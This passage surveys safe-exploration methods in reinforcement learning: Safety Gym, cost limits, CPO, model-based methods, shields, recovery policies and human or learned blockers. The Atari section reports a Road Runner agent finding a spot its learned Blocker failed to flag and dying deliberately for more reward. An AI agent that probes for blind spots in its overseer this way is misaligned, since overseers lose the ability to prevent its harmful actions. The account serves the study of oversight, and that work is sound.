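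The new method explored a simulated 40 by 40 map of Martian terrain in 0.79 seconds of computing with no safety violations. An older method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. Murali and colleagues also report that the new method certified nearly three times as many safe states, 1,979 against 674. That count can't be right as stated, because the map has only 1,600 squares and a sixth of them are unsafe, but the time saving doesn't depend on it. The new method still requires a known L and a safe start.

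### The region and the model limit each other

An agent can collect data only inside its safe region, but it needs data to show that a larger region is safe. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) studies how far the region can grow as the agent collects data. The model gives a set of possible next states for every action in every state. The agent may take an action only if all of these states are safe and it would have another permitted action in each of them.

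Suppose a cart must not pass the 10-metre mark on a track. It can always stay where it is, and one push moves it between 1 and 3 metres. The agent may not push the cart from the 8-metre mark, because the cart might end up at 11 metres. The agent may push it from the 5-metre mark, and finds that the cart moves 1.5 metres. If the effect of a push changes by at most 0.1 metres for each metre of track, a push from the 8-metre mark moves the cart between 1.2 and 1.8 metres. The cart will stop at or before 9.8 metres, so the agent may now push it from the 8-metre mark.

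At 8.5 metres, the same data don't rule out a push moving the cart 1.85 metres, which is too far. But if the agent tries the push at 8 metres and the cart moves 1.4 metres, it learns that a push at 8.5 metres moves the cart at most 1.45 metres, to 9.95. The larger region has led to a better model, which has made the region larger again. Without the assumption that nearby pushes have similar effects, the agent would learn nothing about a push at 8 metres from the trial at 5. Yang and colleagues prove that the region can't grow unless some assumption of this kind lets data from inside it improve the model outside it.

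The method alternates between finding the largest safe region under the current model and using all the data available in that region to improve the model. It comes with a proof that the region never shrinks, the model never becomes less certain, and the process ends at an equilibrium where neither can improve the other. More trials don't help after that, so to improve further the agent would need new outside knowledge, such as a tighter limit on how quickly the effect of a push can change.

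Computing the best possible model exactly is NP-hard, so the practical version of the method uses an approximation that may leave more uncertainty in the model than necessary. On standard control problems, this version expanded the safe region without breaking a constraint and reached an equilibrium within a few rounds. Yang and colleagues assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result and that the initial model includes the true result among its possibilities. If the first push had moved the cart 6 metres, the agent would have broken the limit on its first trial.

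## Safety Gym: capping the expected harm

SafeOpt certifies settings one at a time, which is practical for a controller with two gains. A neural network that controls a walking robot has thousands of adjustable numbers, and nobody can map a safe region in that many dimensions. The robot's owners may also accept some harm, such as a few light knocks against the furniture, as long as the total stays small. Another approach is to count the harm and cap its expected total.

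OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, in November 2019 to test learning programs under a limit on expected harm. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei described the tasks and proposed making such limits the standard way to define safe exploration.

### Two scores instead of one

A constrained Markov decision process is an ordinary Markov decision process with a second score. At every step the agent receives a reward r for its task and, separately, a cost c that measures harm. The agent's problem is to

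maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] while keeping E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d.

E is the average over many runs of the same policy, T is the number of steps in a run, and d is the cost limit the designers choose. This limit applies to the average total, unlike BCOOLER's limits on water temperature, which applied at every moment.

Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the agent can choose between three policies. The first earns a reward of 30 at a cost of 60, the second earns 20 at a cost of 24, and the third earns 12 at a cost of 5. The second policy is the solution, because the first breaks the limit and the third earns less reward and gets no credit for its lower cost. Ray and colleagues defend ignoring differences in cost below the limit, arguing that a safety requirement usually has a point beyond which less harm makes no useful difference.

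A cost limit lets designers choose an acceptable amount of harm and leaves the algorithm to find the penalty that achieves it. If they instead subtract a penalty from a single reward, they have to set its size themselves. OpenAI's release announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Suppose a trip earns 10 and a collision costs 20. In an hour, careful driving completes five trips and earns 50, while reckless driving completes nine trips with one collision and earns 90 − 20 = 70, so the agent learns to drive recklessly. Only a fine above 40 would change this, but the designers can't calculate that figure until they know how many trips each style of driving completes. If they choose a huge fine to be safe, the agent may learn nothing useful.

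Ray and colleagues add that even the right penalty makes only the finished policy safe, and doesn't keep the agent within the limit while it is still learning.

The Safety Gym paper also answers the objection that a cost limit only moves the difficulty, because somebody still has to define the cost. A robot whose cost function leaves out broken windows can break every window and stay within its limit. The paper replies that people could teach a program what counts as harm by the same methods they use to teach it a reward, such as comparing examples of behaviour. It also conjectures, without testing it, that a cost will carry over to new tasks better than a reward does. A rule against hitting people is useful whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another.

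### A price on harm

The Lagrangian method turns the cost limit into an adjustable fine. The agent maximises reward − λ × cost, where λ is the price of one unit of harm. After each batch of runs, the algorithm compares the average cost with the limit and changes the price:

new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (average cost − d)).

Suppose the average cost is 40, the limit is 25, the step size is 0.01 and the penalty weight is 0.50. The new weight is 0.50 + 0.01 × (40 − 25) = 0.65. Suppose also that a shortcut adds 3 to the reward and 5 to the cost. With the old weight, the shortcut was worth 3 − 0.50 × 5 = 0.5, so the agent took it. The new weight reduces that value to 3 − 0.65 × 5 = −0.25, so the agent learns to avoid it. If the average cost later falls to 20, the weight drops by 0.05, and if the average cost is exactly 25, the weight stays the same.

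The penalty weight responds only to harm that has already happened, so it tends to overshoot. Suppose it starts at 0 and a weight of 0.8 would keep the agent at the limit. If the cost is 65 for three batches, the weight rises by 0.4 after each one and reaches 1.2. The agent becomes too cautious and its cost falls to 15, which lowers the weight by only 0.1 per batch. The weight takes four more batches to return to 0.8, and by then the agent may be on its way to exceeding the limit again.

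*Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) describes a remedy from control engineering, in which the penalty weight also responds to how far the cost currently exceeds its limit and how fast it is rising. In Safety Gym tests, this reduced the swings in both cost and reward.

### Limiting each update

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, a method meant to keep every policy during training within the limit or close to it, not just the final one. CPO checks the expected cost of a new policy before adopting it, which is difficult because all the available data comes from the old policy.

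CPO estimates the new policy's cost as

cost of the old policy + (average extra cost of the new actions) / (1 − γ).

The extra cost of an action is how much more harm the agent expects if it takes that action once and then returns to the old policy, rather than following the old policy throughout. CPO averages this extra cost over the states the old policy visited, weighting each action by how often the new policy would choose it there. It then divides the average by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor that makes later costs count for less, and adds the result to the old policy's cost to estimate the new policy's cost. If the old policy's cost is 20, γ is 0.99 and the average extra cost is 0.04, the estimate is 20 + 0.04/0.01 = 24, which is within a limit of 25. If the average extra cost is 0.06, the estimate is 26 and CPO can't make that update.

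This estimate can be badly wrong if the new policy leads to states that the old one rarely visited, because the records contain little about them. CPO therefore allows only new policies within a "trust region" around the old one. It measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ in each state, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and requires the average over states to be at most δ. For example, if δ is 0.01 and the old policy turns left half the time in every state, one update could raise that to about 57% in every state. Limiting the change in actions also limits how far the data distribution can shift before the agent collects new data.

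Achiam and colleagues proved that after an update the expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest average extra cost (or saving) of the new policy in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the second term is 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so in this case the guarantee rules nothing out. They also derived a stricter update that provably never breaks the limit, but its steps would be too small to be practical. CPO's safety in use therefore depends on its estimates being much better than the worst case.

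### Robots, tasks and hazards

Safety Gym has three simulated robots. Point moves on a flat surface and can turn or drive forwards and backwards. Car has two separately driven wheels, which it must coordinate to steer. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it must learn how to walk as well as where to go.

Each robot has three tasks: reaching a series of goal positions, pressing a series of highlighted buttons, or pushing a box to a series of goals. Five kinds of hazard get in the way:

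- marked areas on the floor that the robot should not enter
- fragile vases that it should not touch or move
- fixed pillars
- buttons other than the highlighted one
- moving objects called gremlins

The robot senses these objects through simulated lidar, which indicates how close each kind of object is in each direction. The program rearranges the layout before every run, so the robot can't memorise a safe route. Eighteen tasks have hazards, at one of two densities, and nine have none, to check whether a robot can do the task at all.

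In the standard tests, any step with an unsafe contact counts as one unsafe step, whatever the robot touches. A run lasts 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the limit at an average of 25 unsafe steps per run, or 2.5%. They trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million. Even if runs had averaged exactly 25 unsafe steps throughout training, Point would have had 250,000 unsafe steps and Doggo 2.5 million. These steps do no damage in a simulator, but a real robot could not learn this way.

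### What the 2019 tests found

The group compared five algorithms. Two of them, PPO and TRPO, are standard learning algorithms that ignore harm. Another two are the same algorithms with a Lagrangian penalty for harm, and the fifth is CPO. The table gives averages over the 18 tasks, with three training runs per task, as percentages of plain PPO's results.

| Algorithm | Final reward | Final excess over the limit | Average cost over all of training |
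|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO | 109% | 113% | 100% |
| PPO with a price on harm | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |
| TRPO with a price on harm | 33% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |

If plain PPO ended with a cost of 125 on some task, against a limit of 25, these percentages would put CPO at about 84 and TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty on harm at about 27. The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit, while CPO far exceeded it. CPO's result contradicted the 2017 findings of Achiam and colleagues, who had tested it on simpler simulated robots. Ray and colleagues blamed errors in CPO's approximations and inferred that the new tasks were harder. They had also left out a learned failure predictor that the 2017 version used, and they warned that their hand-tuned settings might not show any of the algorithms at its best.

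Limiting harm with the Lagrangian methods cut reward to between a quarter and a third of plain PPO's. With the Doggo robot, Lagrangian PPO earned no reward and Lagrangian TRPO earned 5% of plain PPO's, although plain PPO had learned to walk well. The robots trained with Lagrangian methods also did considerable harm during training, on average about a quarter as much as with plain PPO, though the limit allows part of that harm.

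Researchers still use Safety Gym, but the 2019 scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested their method on five simulated tasks, including a Safety Gym task where a robot must reach a goal. The method stayed within the cost limit throughout training, in 25 runs per task. These results are not directly comparable with the 2019 scores, because the method started with a set of recorded runs and the 2019 agents started with no data. Researchers have moved from asking how quickly an agent learns to respect a limit to asking whether an agent with some prior knowledge can improve without ever breaking it.

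### Rare disasters under an average limit

The main weakness of the constrained formulation is that it limits only the average cost. A policy meets a limit of 25 if half its runs cost 0 and half cost 50. A policy also meets it if 39 runs out of 40 are harmless and the other is spent entirely inside a hazard, at a cost of 1,000. The designers of a factory robot would be unlikely to consider either policy equivalent to one that costs 25 in every run.

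One remedy is to cap how often runs may exceed the limit. The designers could require, for example, that at most 1% of runs have a cost above 25. But rare events provide little data. If 1% of runs exceed the limit, a batch of 100 runs will contain no such run about 37% of the time, and the agent will then have no sign of danger.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid counting rare events by using the mean and spread of the costs. Cantelli's inequality states that if a run's cost has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability that it reaches a higher level ℓ is at most

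σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²).

With a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 5 and a limit of 25, the bound is 25/(25 + 225) = 10%. The policy that costs 0 or 50 fails because its mean equals the limit and its spread is large. The inequality holds for every distribution with the same mean and spread, so it can overstate the risk. If the costs in the first example followed a normal distribution, only about 0.1% of runs would exceed 25. An agent trained this way may give up reward to avoid a risk that is already tiny.

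The Canary algorithm builds this bound into CPO's updates. In three simulated environments, it was the only method tested that reliably kept the share of bad runs below the chosen level during training. But like CPO's, its worst-case guarantee becomes very loose when the discount factor is close to 1.

### Learning the limit by breaking it

The second criticism is that the agent usually discovers the limit by exceeding it. The Lagrangian penalty starts rising only after the average cost has passed 25. Ray and colleagues acknowledged a more basic problem, which is that the standard algorithms they tested build no model of the world and discard old data, so the agent has to keep having accidents to learn about them.

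Most responses since then give the agent a model that predicts the results of its actions, so that it can have its accidents in simulation. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) trains a model that also estimates its own uncertainty. The agent may use a policy only if the policy's expected cost is within the limit under every model still plausible. Lu and colleagues applied the same kind of test to ranges of cooling settings.

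ActSafe first ignores the reward and picks the permitted policy expected to pass through the situations where its model's predictions are most uncertain. The resulting data narrows the range of plausible models, which enlarges the set of permitted policies, much as SafeOpt's expanders enlarge its safe set. After a fixed number of runs, ActSafe switches to maximising reward.

As and colleagues proved that, with high probability, ActSafe stays within the cost limit in every run and ends up close to the best policy it could safely reach. The proof assumes that the agent starts with at least one safe policy, that random disturbances follow a bell curve, and that the system's behaviour is smooth in the sense SafeOpt requires, with a limit on the same kind of norm. On two small control problems, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe explored for ten runs without incurring any cost, while a version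 that relied on its average forecast broke the constraints.

For Safety Gym, ActSafe replaced the Gaussian process with several neural networks and gave the robot camera images instead of lidar. A network with random initial weights can't forecast anything, so the agent first collected data for 200,000 steps, less than 5% of its total experience, without having to be safe. After that, ActSafe broke the limit much less than the methods it was compared with, though it earned slightly less reward than one of them. It still committed some violations, and a real robot would need some other way to get through the first 200,000 steps safely.

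### A running total and a fallback policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a cautious policy that already works, obtained from a simulator or from past records. Its method, SOOPER, tracks the total harm so far in the current run. Before each action, it adds this total to a pessimistic forecast of the harm that would follow if the agent took the action and then handed control to the cautious policy for the rest of the run. If the sum is below the limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over.

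Suppose the limit is 25 and the agent has incurred a cost of 10 so far. If the forecast for its next action is 12, the sum is 22 and it may go ahead. Later it has incurred 14 and the forecast is 13. The sum is 27, so the fallback policy acts instead. (The actual calculation also discounts later costs.)

The agent practises in its learned model. A run there ends as soon as the fallback policy would take over, and the agent gets a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback would have earned from that point. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback whenever it can safely do better itself. It also gets a bonus for visiting situations where its model is uncertain, so it can explore and pursue the task at the same time. ActSafe, by contrast, may perform very badly during its first stage.

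With high probability, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the limit in every run, and its average regret per run shrinks towards zero. Besides assumptions similar to ActSafe's, the proof requires that, from any state, the fallback policy causes no more expected harm than the best permitted policy would. This condition is demanding because a fallback policy that drives safely on a familiar route may still be unable to recover if it takes over from the learner in the middle of a skid.

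Wendl and colleagues trained cautious policies in deliberately inaccurate simulators for five tasks, then let SOOPER improve them under the correct dynamics. Of the four methods they compared, only SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five tasks. They also tested it on a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around three tyres to reach a goal, and the controller made 60 decisions per second. In five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of the cautious policy, and the measured harm stayed within the limit throughout.

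### Checking a sample of possible worlds

The worst plausible model is usually too hard to find exactly. ActSafe approximates it. SOOPER instead adds a penalty for uncertainty, which can make the agent more cautious than necessary. Vignola and colleagues draw a random sample of possible models and require the policy to stay within a slightly lowered limit under each one. If at least one sampled model is close enough to reality, a policy that meets this requirement is also safe in reality, because the lowered limit makes up for the remaining difference.

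Exploration follows a similar rule. A policy must be expected to encounter a minimum amount of uncertainty. If the policy with the highest reward already meets this requirement, the agent uses it without extra exploration. If no safe policy meets it, there is little left to learn safely and exploration ends.

The proof needs many samples. The required number is about

log(1/p) × exp(n × (B²/2 + φ)),

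where p is the accepted chance that no sampled model is close enough, n is how many numbers describe the state, B limits how far reality may differ from the initial model, and φ grows as the required closeness gets stricter. With p = 0.05, B = 2 and φ = 1, the formula gives about 1,200 samples for two numbers and almost 500,000 for four. Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples on the pendulum and the pole on a cart, and only five neural networks on larger tasks. They acknowledge that the neural version has no guarantee. Even the main tests on the two small problems used a quicker way of sampling that the proof doesn't cover.

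The method still worked well in practice. On the two small problems it never broke the limit, while a version that checked only the average model did. The group also tested it on the same kind of remote-controlled car that Wendl and colleagues used. They first recorded 25,000 steps of safe but mediocre driving, then let the agent learn for 75 runs, and repeated the experiment three times. Cost was the energy lost in collisions with the tyres, and the limit of 15 allowed light contact. The agent improved on its initial policy and stayed within the limit, while the version that used only an average forecast had higher costs.

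Yarden As and Andreas Krause worked on all three methods, so the results do not come from independent groups. The methods limit only the expected cost, so a policy that has a cost of 0 in half its runs and 50 in the other half would satisfy their guarantees at a limit of 25. They also all assume that somebody resets the system after each run, which is easy with a toy car in a laboratory but impossible with a rover in a crater.

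### Staying safe while people judge the results

Companies train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of the chatbot's answers replace a programmed reward. A constrained version aims to make the answers as helpful as possible while keeping their average harmlessness above a threshold. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires every policy used during training to meet the threshold, including the slightly altered policies that its method tries out to learn which changes people prefer.

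Their method adds a "barrier" to the objective, which becomes

helpfulness + η × log(margin),

where the margin is how far average harmlessness lies above the threshold and η is a small constant. The barrier's push away from the threshold is proportional to η/margin. With η = 0.1, the push is 0.2 at a margin of 0.5 and 2 at a margin of 0.05. The method also limits each update so that the margin can shrink by at most half. A margin of 0.4 can fall to 0.2 and then to 0.1, but no single update can take it to zero. A Lagrangian price, by contrast, starts to rise only once the policy has crossed the threshold.

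The method estimates the margin from yes-or-no judgments, so it uses the lowest value consistent with the answers. Chen and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every policy it uses stays above the threshold. They assume that the initial policy is safe, that small changes to a policy have limited effects, and that a known formula relates people's answers to the true quality of what they judge. They also assume that near the threshold there is always some change that makes the policy safer.

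The group compared the barrier method with a Lagrangian method over 2,000 updates on a small artificial problem with six states and three safety requirements. The barrier method's policies never broke a requirement, while the Lagrangian method's policies broke one 66.6% of the time when the feedback was fairly accurate and 68.9% of the time when it was noisier.

They then adjusted eight numbers in an add-on to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model. Here 43.5% of the Lagrangian method's policies fell below the threshold, and again none of the barrier method's did. The barrier method raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, while the Lagrangian method raised it to 2.94. As with ActSafe, staying safe meant a smaller improvement.

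In these tests, two other AI models scored the answers instead of people, and the program turned the scores into noisy simulated judgments. To estimate the margin, it collected 256 judgments on each of 1,024 answers at every update, or about 79 million over 300 updates. That total excludes the comparisons it needed to choose a direction. By the group's formula, halving the final error would take about 256 times as many judgments. The threshold applies to an average over many answers, so a policy can satisfy it at every stage of training and still give some people harmful answers.

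## Atari games with a human who blocks actions

A person watching a learning agent can block a particular disastrous action, which a limit on average harm can't do. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this kind of oversight on three Atari games. They wanted to know whether an agent could learn a task without a single catastrophe, and how much of a person's time that would take. A person blocked the agent's catastrophic actions for about four hours, and then a neural network trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking.

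At every step, the overseer sees the state of the game and the action the agent proposes. If the action is catastrophic, the overseer sends a safe one to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty. Saunders and colleagues call an action catastrophic if the overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For a car that is learning to drive, hitting a pedestrian would be catastrophic, while driving too slowly would be tolerable. The overseer's decisions define harm, so nobody has to define it in advance.

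The program records each state, the proposed action and whether the human overseer blocked it. The "Blocker", an image-recognition network, learns to predict these decisions. It gives every proposed action a danger score and blocks any that score above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold low because they preferred blocking some safe actions to missing a dangerous one. The human overseer then stops watching, and the Blocker permanently takes over.

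### Three games

Nothing in an Atari game is a real catastrophe, so the researchers chose one outcome in each game to count as one. Two of the researchers acted as overseers and slowed the games down so they could react in time. The Blocker then supervised 12 to 24 hours of training at normal speed.

| Game | Catastrophe | Without oversight | With blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 | 0 |
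| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | More than 10,000 | 0 |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on Level 1 | More than 10,000 (0.005 per frame) | 0.0001 per frame |

An overseer can prevent all of these at the last moment, for example by moving the paddle up. To prevent the loss of a point in Pong, the overseer would have to be good at the game, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier.

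Blocking did not seem to slow learning. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the group used it on other agents, including one they had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

The method failed in Road Runner, where the player runs from a coyote. Agents tend to learn to die at the right moment so that they repeat part of Level 1, where they earn more points than on the harder Level 2. An early Blocker prevented the usual ways of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker presumably allowed this because the position looked unlike the others. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

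The group spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker. This cut deaths from 20 to 1 per 10,000 frames. A Blocker that rarely makes mistakes may be good enough for an agent that gets into danger only by chance. In Road Runner, though, dying led to more reward, so the agent repeated any fatal move that the Blocker missed.

### Why a large penalty was not enough

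Saunders and colleagues also trained agents with a penalty for each catastrophe but no blocking after the initial phase. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain by causing a catastrophe. The penalized agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games.

In Pong, the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. Once the agent avoids the forbidden zone, its recent data contains no penalties, and later updates can overwrite what it learned from earlier penalties. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

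The group checked this by counting the catastrophes that a blocked agent attempted, which came to about 12 per 1,000 games. When they made the agent's choices deterministic but let it keep learning, the number rose to 79. When they also stopped the learning, the number fell to zero.

### The cost of each example

The human time needed to train a Blocker is

time per observation × observations per attempted catastrophe × attempted catastrophes needed.

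In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples. Each example therefore took a little over two minutes of watching, and all 120 took 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

The number of observations per attempt rose to about 100,000 as the agent learned to avoid the forbidden zone. If the agent had been this careful from the start, collecting the examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of continuous watching, with 22 hours for each example. Training a Blocker therefore takes more human time when the agent is safer or learns faster.

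Some dangers also appear only late in training. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can fall off ledges, agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimated that overseeing an agent for that many frames would take a human at least a year. At 0.8 seconds per frame, the rate for Pong, it would take two and a half years of continuous work.

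Blocking can prevent the agent from producing the examples that a Blocker needs. In Space Invaders, the overseer stopped the agent from shooting the left-hand barrier, and the agent then stayed to the left of it, where it received no penalties. It seldom went under the other two barriers, so the overseer had few chances to label shots at them. The group estimated that labelling would otherwise take 70 hours, and avoided this by starting some games with the agent in the middle or on the right. More generally, they suggested using agents that look for catastrophes early on, and letting the overseer rest while the agent is in familiar situations.

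### A backup controller for a gas turbine

Automatic overseers avoid this human labor but need another way to tell which actions are dangerous. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) combines a backup policy with a "safety function", which estimates the lowest reward the agent would receive if it took a given action and then followed the backup policy. The agent explores only actions for which this estimate is high enough, and the backup policy brings it back if it enters an unknown state. The backup policy can be the plant's existing controller or a policy trained to maximize the lowest future reward.

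They tested the method on a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. More fuel produces more power but can cause humming in the combustion chamber, which damages the turbine if it gets too strong. The controller can change the fuel level by 0.05 per step. Each step multiplies the humming level by twice the new fuel level, so humming grows whenever fuel is above 0.5. A reward below −1 counts as damage.

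At a fuel level of 0.8 and a humming level of 2.5, the reward is 2.34, about twice the long-run average of the best policy, but damage is already unavoidable. Even if the controller cuts the fuel at every step, humming rises to 3.75, 5.25, 6.83 and 8.19, and the fourth reward is −1.17. A check on the current reward would therefore approve this state, much as the one-step check did in the cooling example.

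The agent explored most of the region it could safely reach without damaging the simulated turbine, and collected enough data to learn an optimal policy. It explored a smaller area when its fallback was learned from only 324 recorded steps, because that fallback was less capable.

### Shields computed from a model

A shield is a blocker that a program derives from written safety rules and a rough model of the system. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out per second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. After opening or closing the valve, the controller must leave it that way for three seconds.

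The program treats the problem as a game against an opponent who chooses the worst flows the model allows. It finds every state from which the controller can obey the rules forever, and blocks any action that might lead out of this set. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because opening it at 94 could add 6 litres in three seconds and fill the tank. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve until there are at least 4 litres, since 3 could drain away after the valve closes. Within these limits, the agent can learn to heat the water cheaply.

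In a simulated driving task, an agent with a shield never crashed and learned faster than one without, which was still crashing at the end of training. However, the shield guarantees safety only if its model is accurate. If 3 litres could flow into the tank per second, more than the model assumes, opening the valve at 93 litres could make it overflow. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) builds on a framework that also uses a model of the machine, and allows only actions it can prove safe.

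### Critics that overestimate danger

When no such model is available, the agent can learn to predict failure using a safety critic, a network that estimates the probability that an action will lead to a future failure. An ordinary critic may be wrong about actions it has little data on, and if its estimate is too low, the agent may choose a dangerous action. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) therefore train the critic to overestimate the probability of failure. Training raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data, so unfamiliar actions look more dangerous.

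If the threshold is 0.05 and the critic gives the proposed action a 0.12 probability of failure, the agent draws again from its policy, up to 100 times. It then takes the least risky action, even if none meets the threshold.

On five simulated robot tasks, this reduced catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods. Failures still occurred early in training, even with the permitted probability of failure set to zero. An agent without earlier data has to fail a few times before it can learn to avoid failure, as the Safety Gym agents of 2019 did.

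### A second policy that retreats

In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) trained the critic on some failures before the agent started. For a navigation task, for example, they deliberately steered towards obstacles and recorded the results. The agent has a task policy, which proposes actions to earn reward, and a recovery policy, which is trained to reduce risk. Whenever the critic rates a proposed action as too risky, the recovery policy acts instead.

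The method also avoids the long wait for examples that occurred in Pong, because people produce the failures on purpose. In a simulated task of pulling a block from a group without toppling the others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance. On a surgical research robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles, Recovery RL achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method, though each method had only three training runs.

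### What a blocked agent learns

Suppose the task policy proposes moving the robot's arm forward into an obstacle, and the recovery policy moves it back. If the program records only the backward movement, the task policy learns nothing about its proposal and may repeat it indefinitely. Recovery RL instead records the proposal to move forward together with the result, so the task policy learns that this proposal makes no progress. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task.

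But what the agent learns is true only while the recovery policy is on. In its data, moving towards the obstacle leads to a harmless retreat. Without the recovery policy, the same action leads to a collision.

Alshiekh and colleagues did not fully solve this problem with shields. If the agent gets the replacement action's reward for its own unsafe proposal, it has no reason to stop making that proposal. If it gets a penalty instead, it will probably learn to avoid the proposal, but this isn't guaranteed. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in either case, and Saunders and colleagues conclude the same about their Blocker. Keeping a blocker on is reasonable if it is reliable and takes little compute to run, but it makes any weakness in the blocker permanent.

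### Situations the blocker has not seen

A Blocker is trained on the situations that an unskilled agent gets into, but later has to oversee a skilled agent in different ones. Saunders and colleagues propose having the person label more data as the agent's behaviour changes. They also suggest a detector that refers unfamiliar situations to the person, though it would have to catch every new kind of catastrophe. The theorems about asking a mentor assume a perfect measure of unfamiliarity for much the same reason.

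A conservative critic treats unfamiliar actions as dangerous, so it blocks some harmless ones. A shield needs no examples, so it works even in states the agent has never visited, as long as the model covers them.

In most of the Recovery RL tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy couldn't get the agent out of it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest using the critic to call a person at such moments.

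### Robots that learn from corrections

People now often correct real robots during training, though mainly to speed up learning. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) treats human takeovers as an established way to collect training data. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe an influential system, HIL-SERL, in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, published in *Science Robotics* in 2025.

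The operator demonstrates a task 20 to 30 times. The robot then practises, and the operator uses a 3D mouse to take over when the robot gets stuck or is heading for a state it can't recover from. The operator takes over often at first and less often as the robot improves. The program stores the corrections with the demonstrations and draws half of every training batch from this collection, so the robot keeps learning from old corrections. This may protect it against the kind of forgetting seen in Pong.

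The robots succeeded in every test after 1 to 2.5 hours of training on most tasks and 6 hours on fitting a timing belt. The tasks included inserting a memory card into a motherboard and assembling a shelf. Robots that only imitated people succeeded 49.7% of the time on average. In addition to the operator, a low-level controller served as a safeguard by limiting the robot's movements during contact. Live correction was impractical for whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, so the robot learned that task from 30 demonstrations and its own practice.

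People sometimes correct an agent for reasons other than danger. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot and tended to step in when its progress stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70% of corrections, depending on the person or task. A Blocker trained on these corrections would learn to recognise slow progress as much as danger. *ROVE* (2026) likewise treats corrections of humanoid robots as mixed in quality.

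If an operator corrects a robot that has drifted off course and the robot then completes the task, the final reward may also reinforce the drifting. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) criticises existing methods for learning equally from every step of such an attempt. Luo, Xu and colleagues advise operators against repeated long interventions that end in success, because these make the robot overestimate its chance of success. A method called RLIF gives a negative reward when each takeover starts, much like the penalty in the Atari experiments.

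Other programs now make most of the corrections themselves. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, trained a model to detect unproductive exploration and steer the robot back, which cut human interventions by 57%. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, compared UniIntervene++ with the earlier HIL-SERL and UniIntervene on five tasks with a real robot arm. People controlled the arm for 54% of training steps with HIL-SERL, 19% with UniIntervene and 0.77% with UniIntervene++. The trained robots succeeded in 84%, 84% and 90% of tests, respectively.

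UniIntervene++ chooses between the robot's own policy and two helpers. One steers the arm towards a point on a successful demonstration, and the other follows a program of movements written for the task. The system regularly makes the robot work alone for a short period so that it doesn't depend on the helpers. This period gets longer after repeated good results and shorter after unsafe ones. On a task of moving a ring, the robot's policy was in control 36% of the time early on and 91% by the end, while its success rate without help rose from zero to 88%. The researchers did not test how much of these increases came from the periods of working alone.

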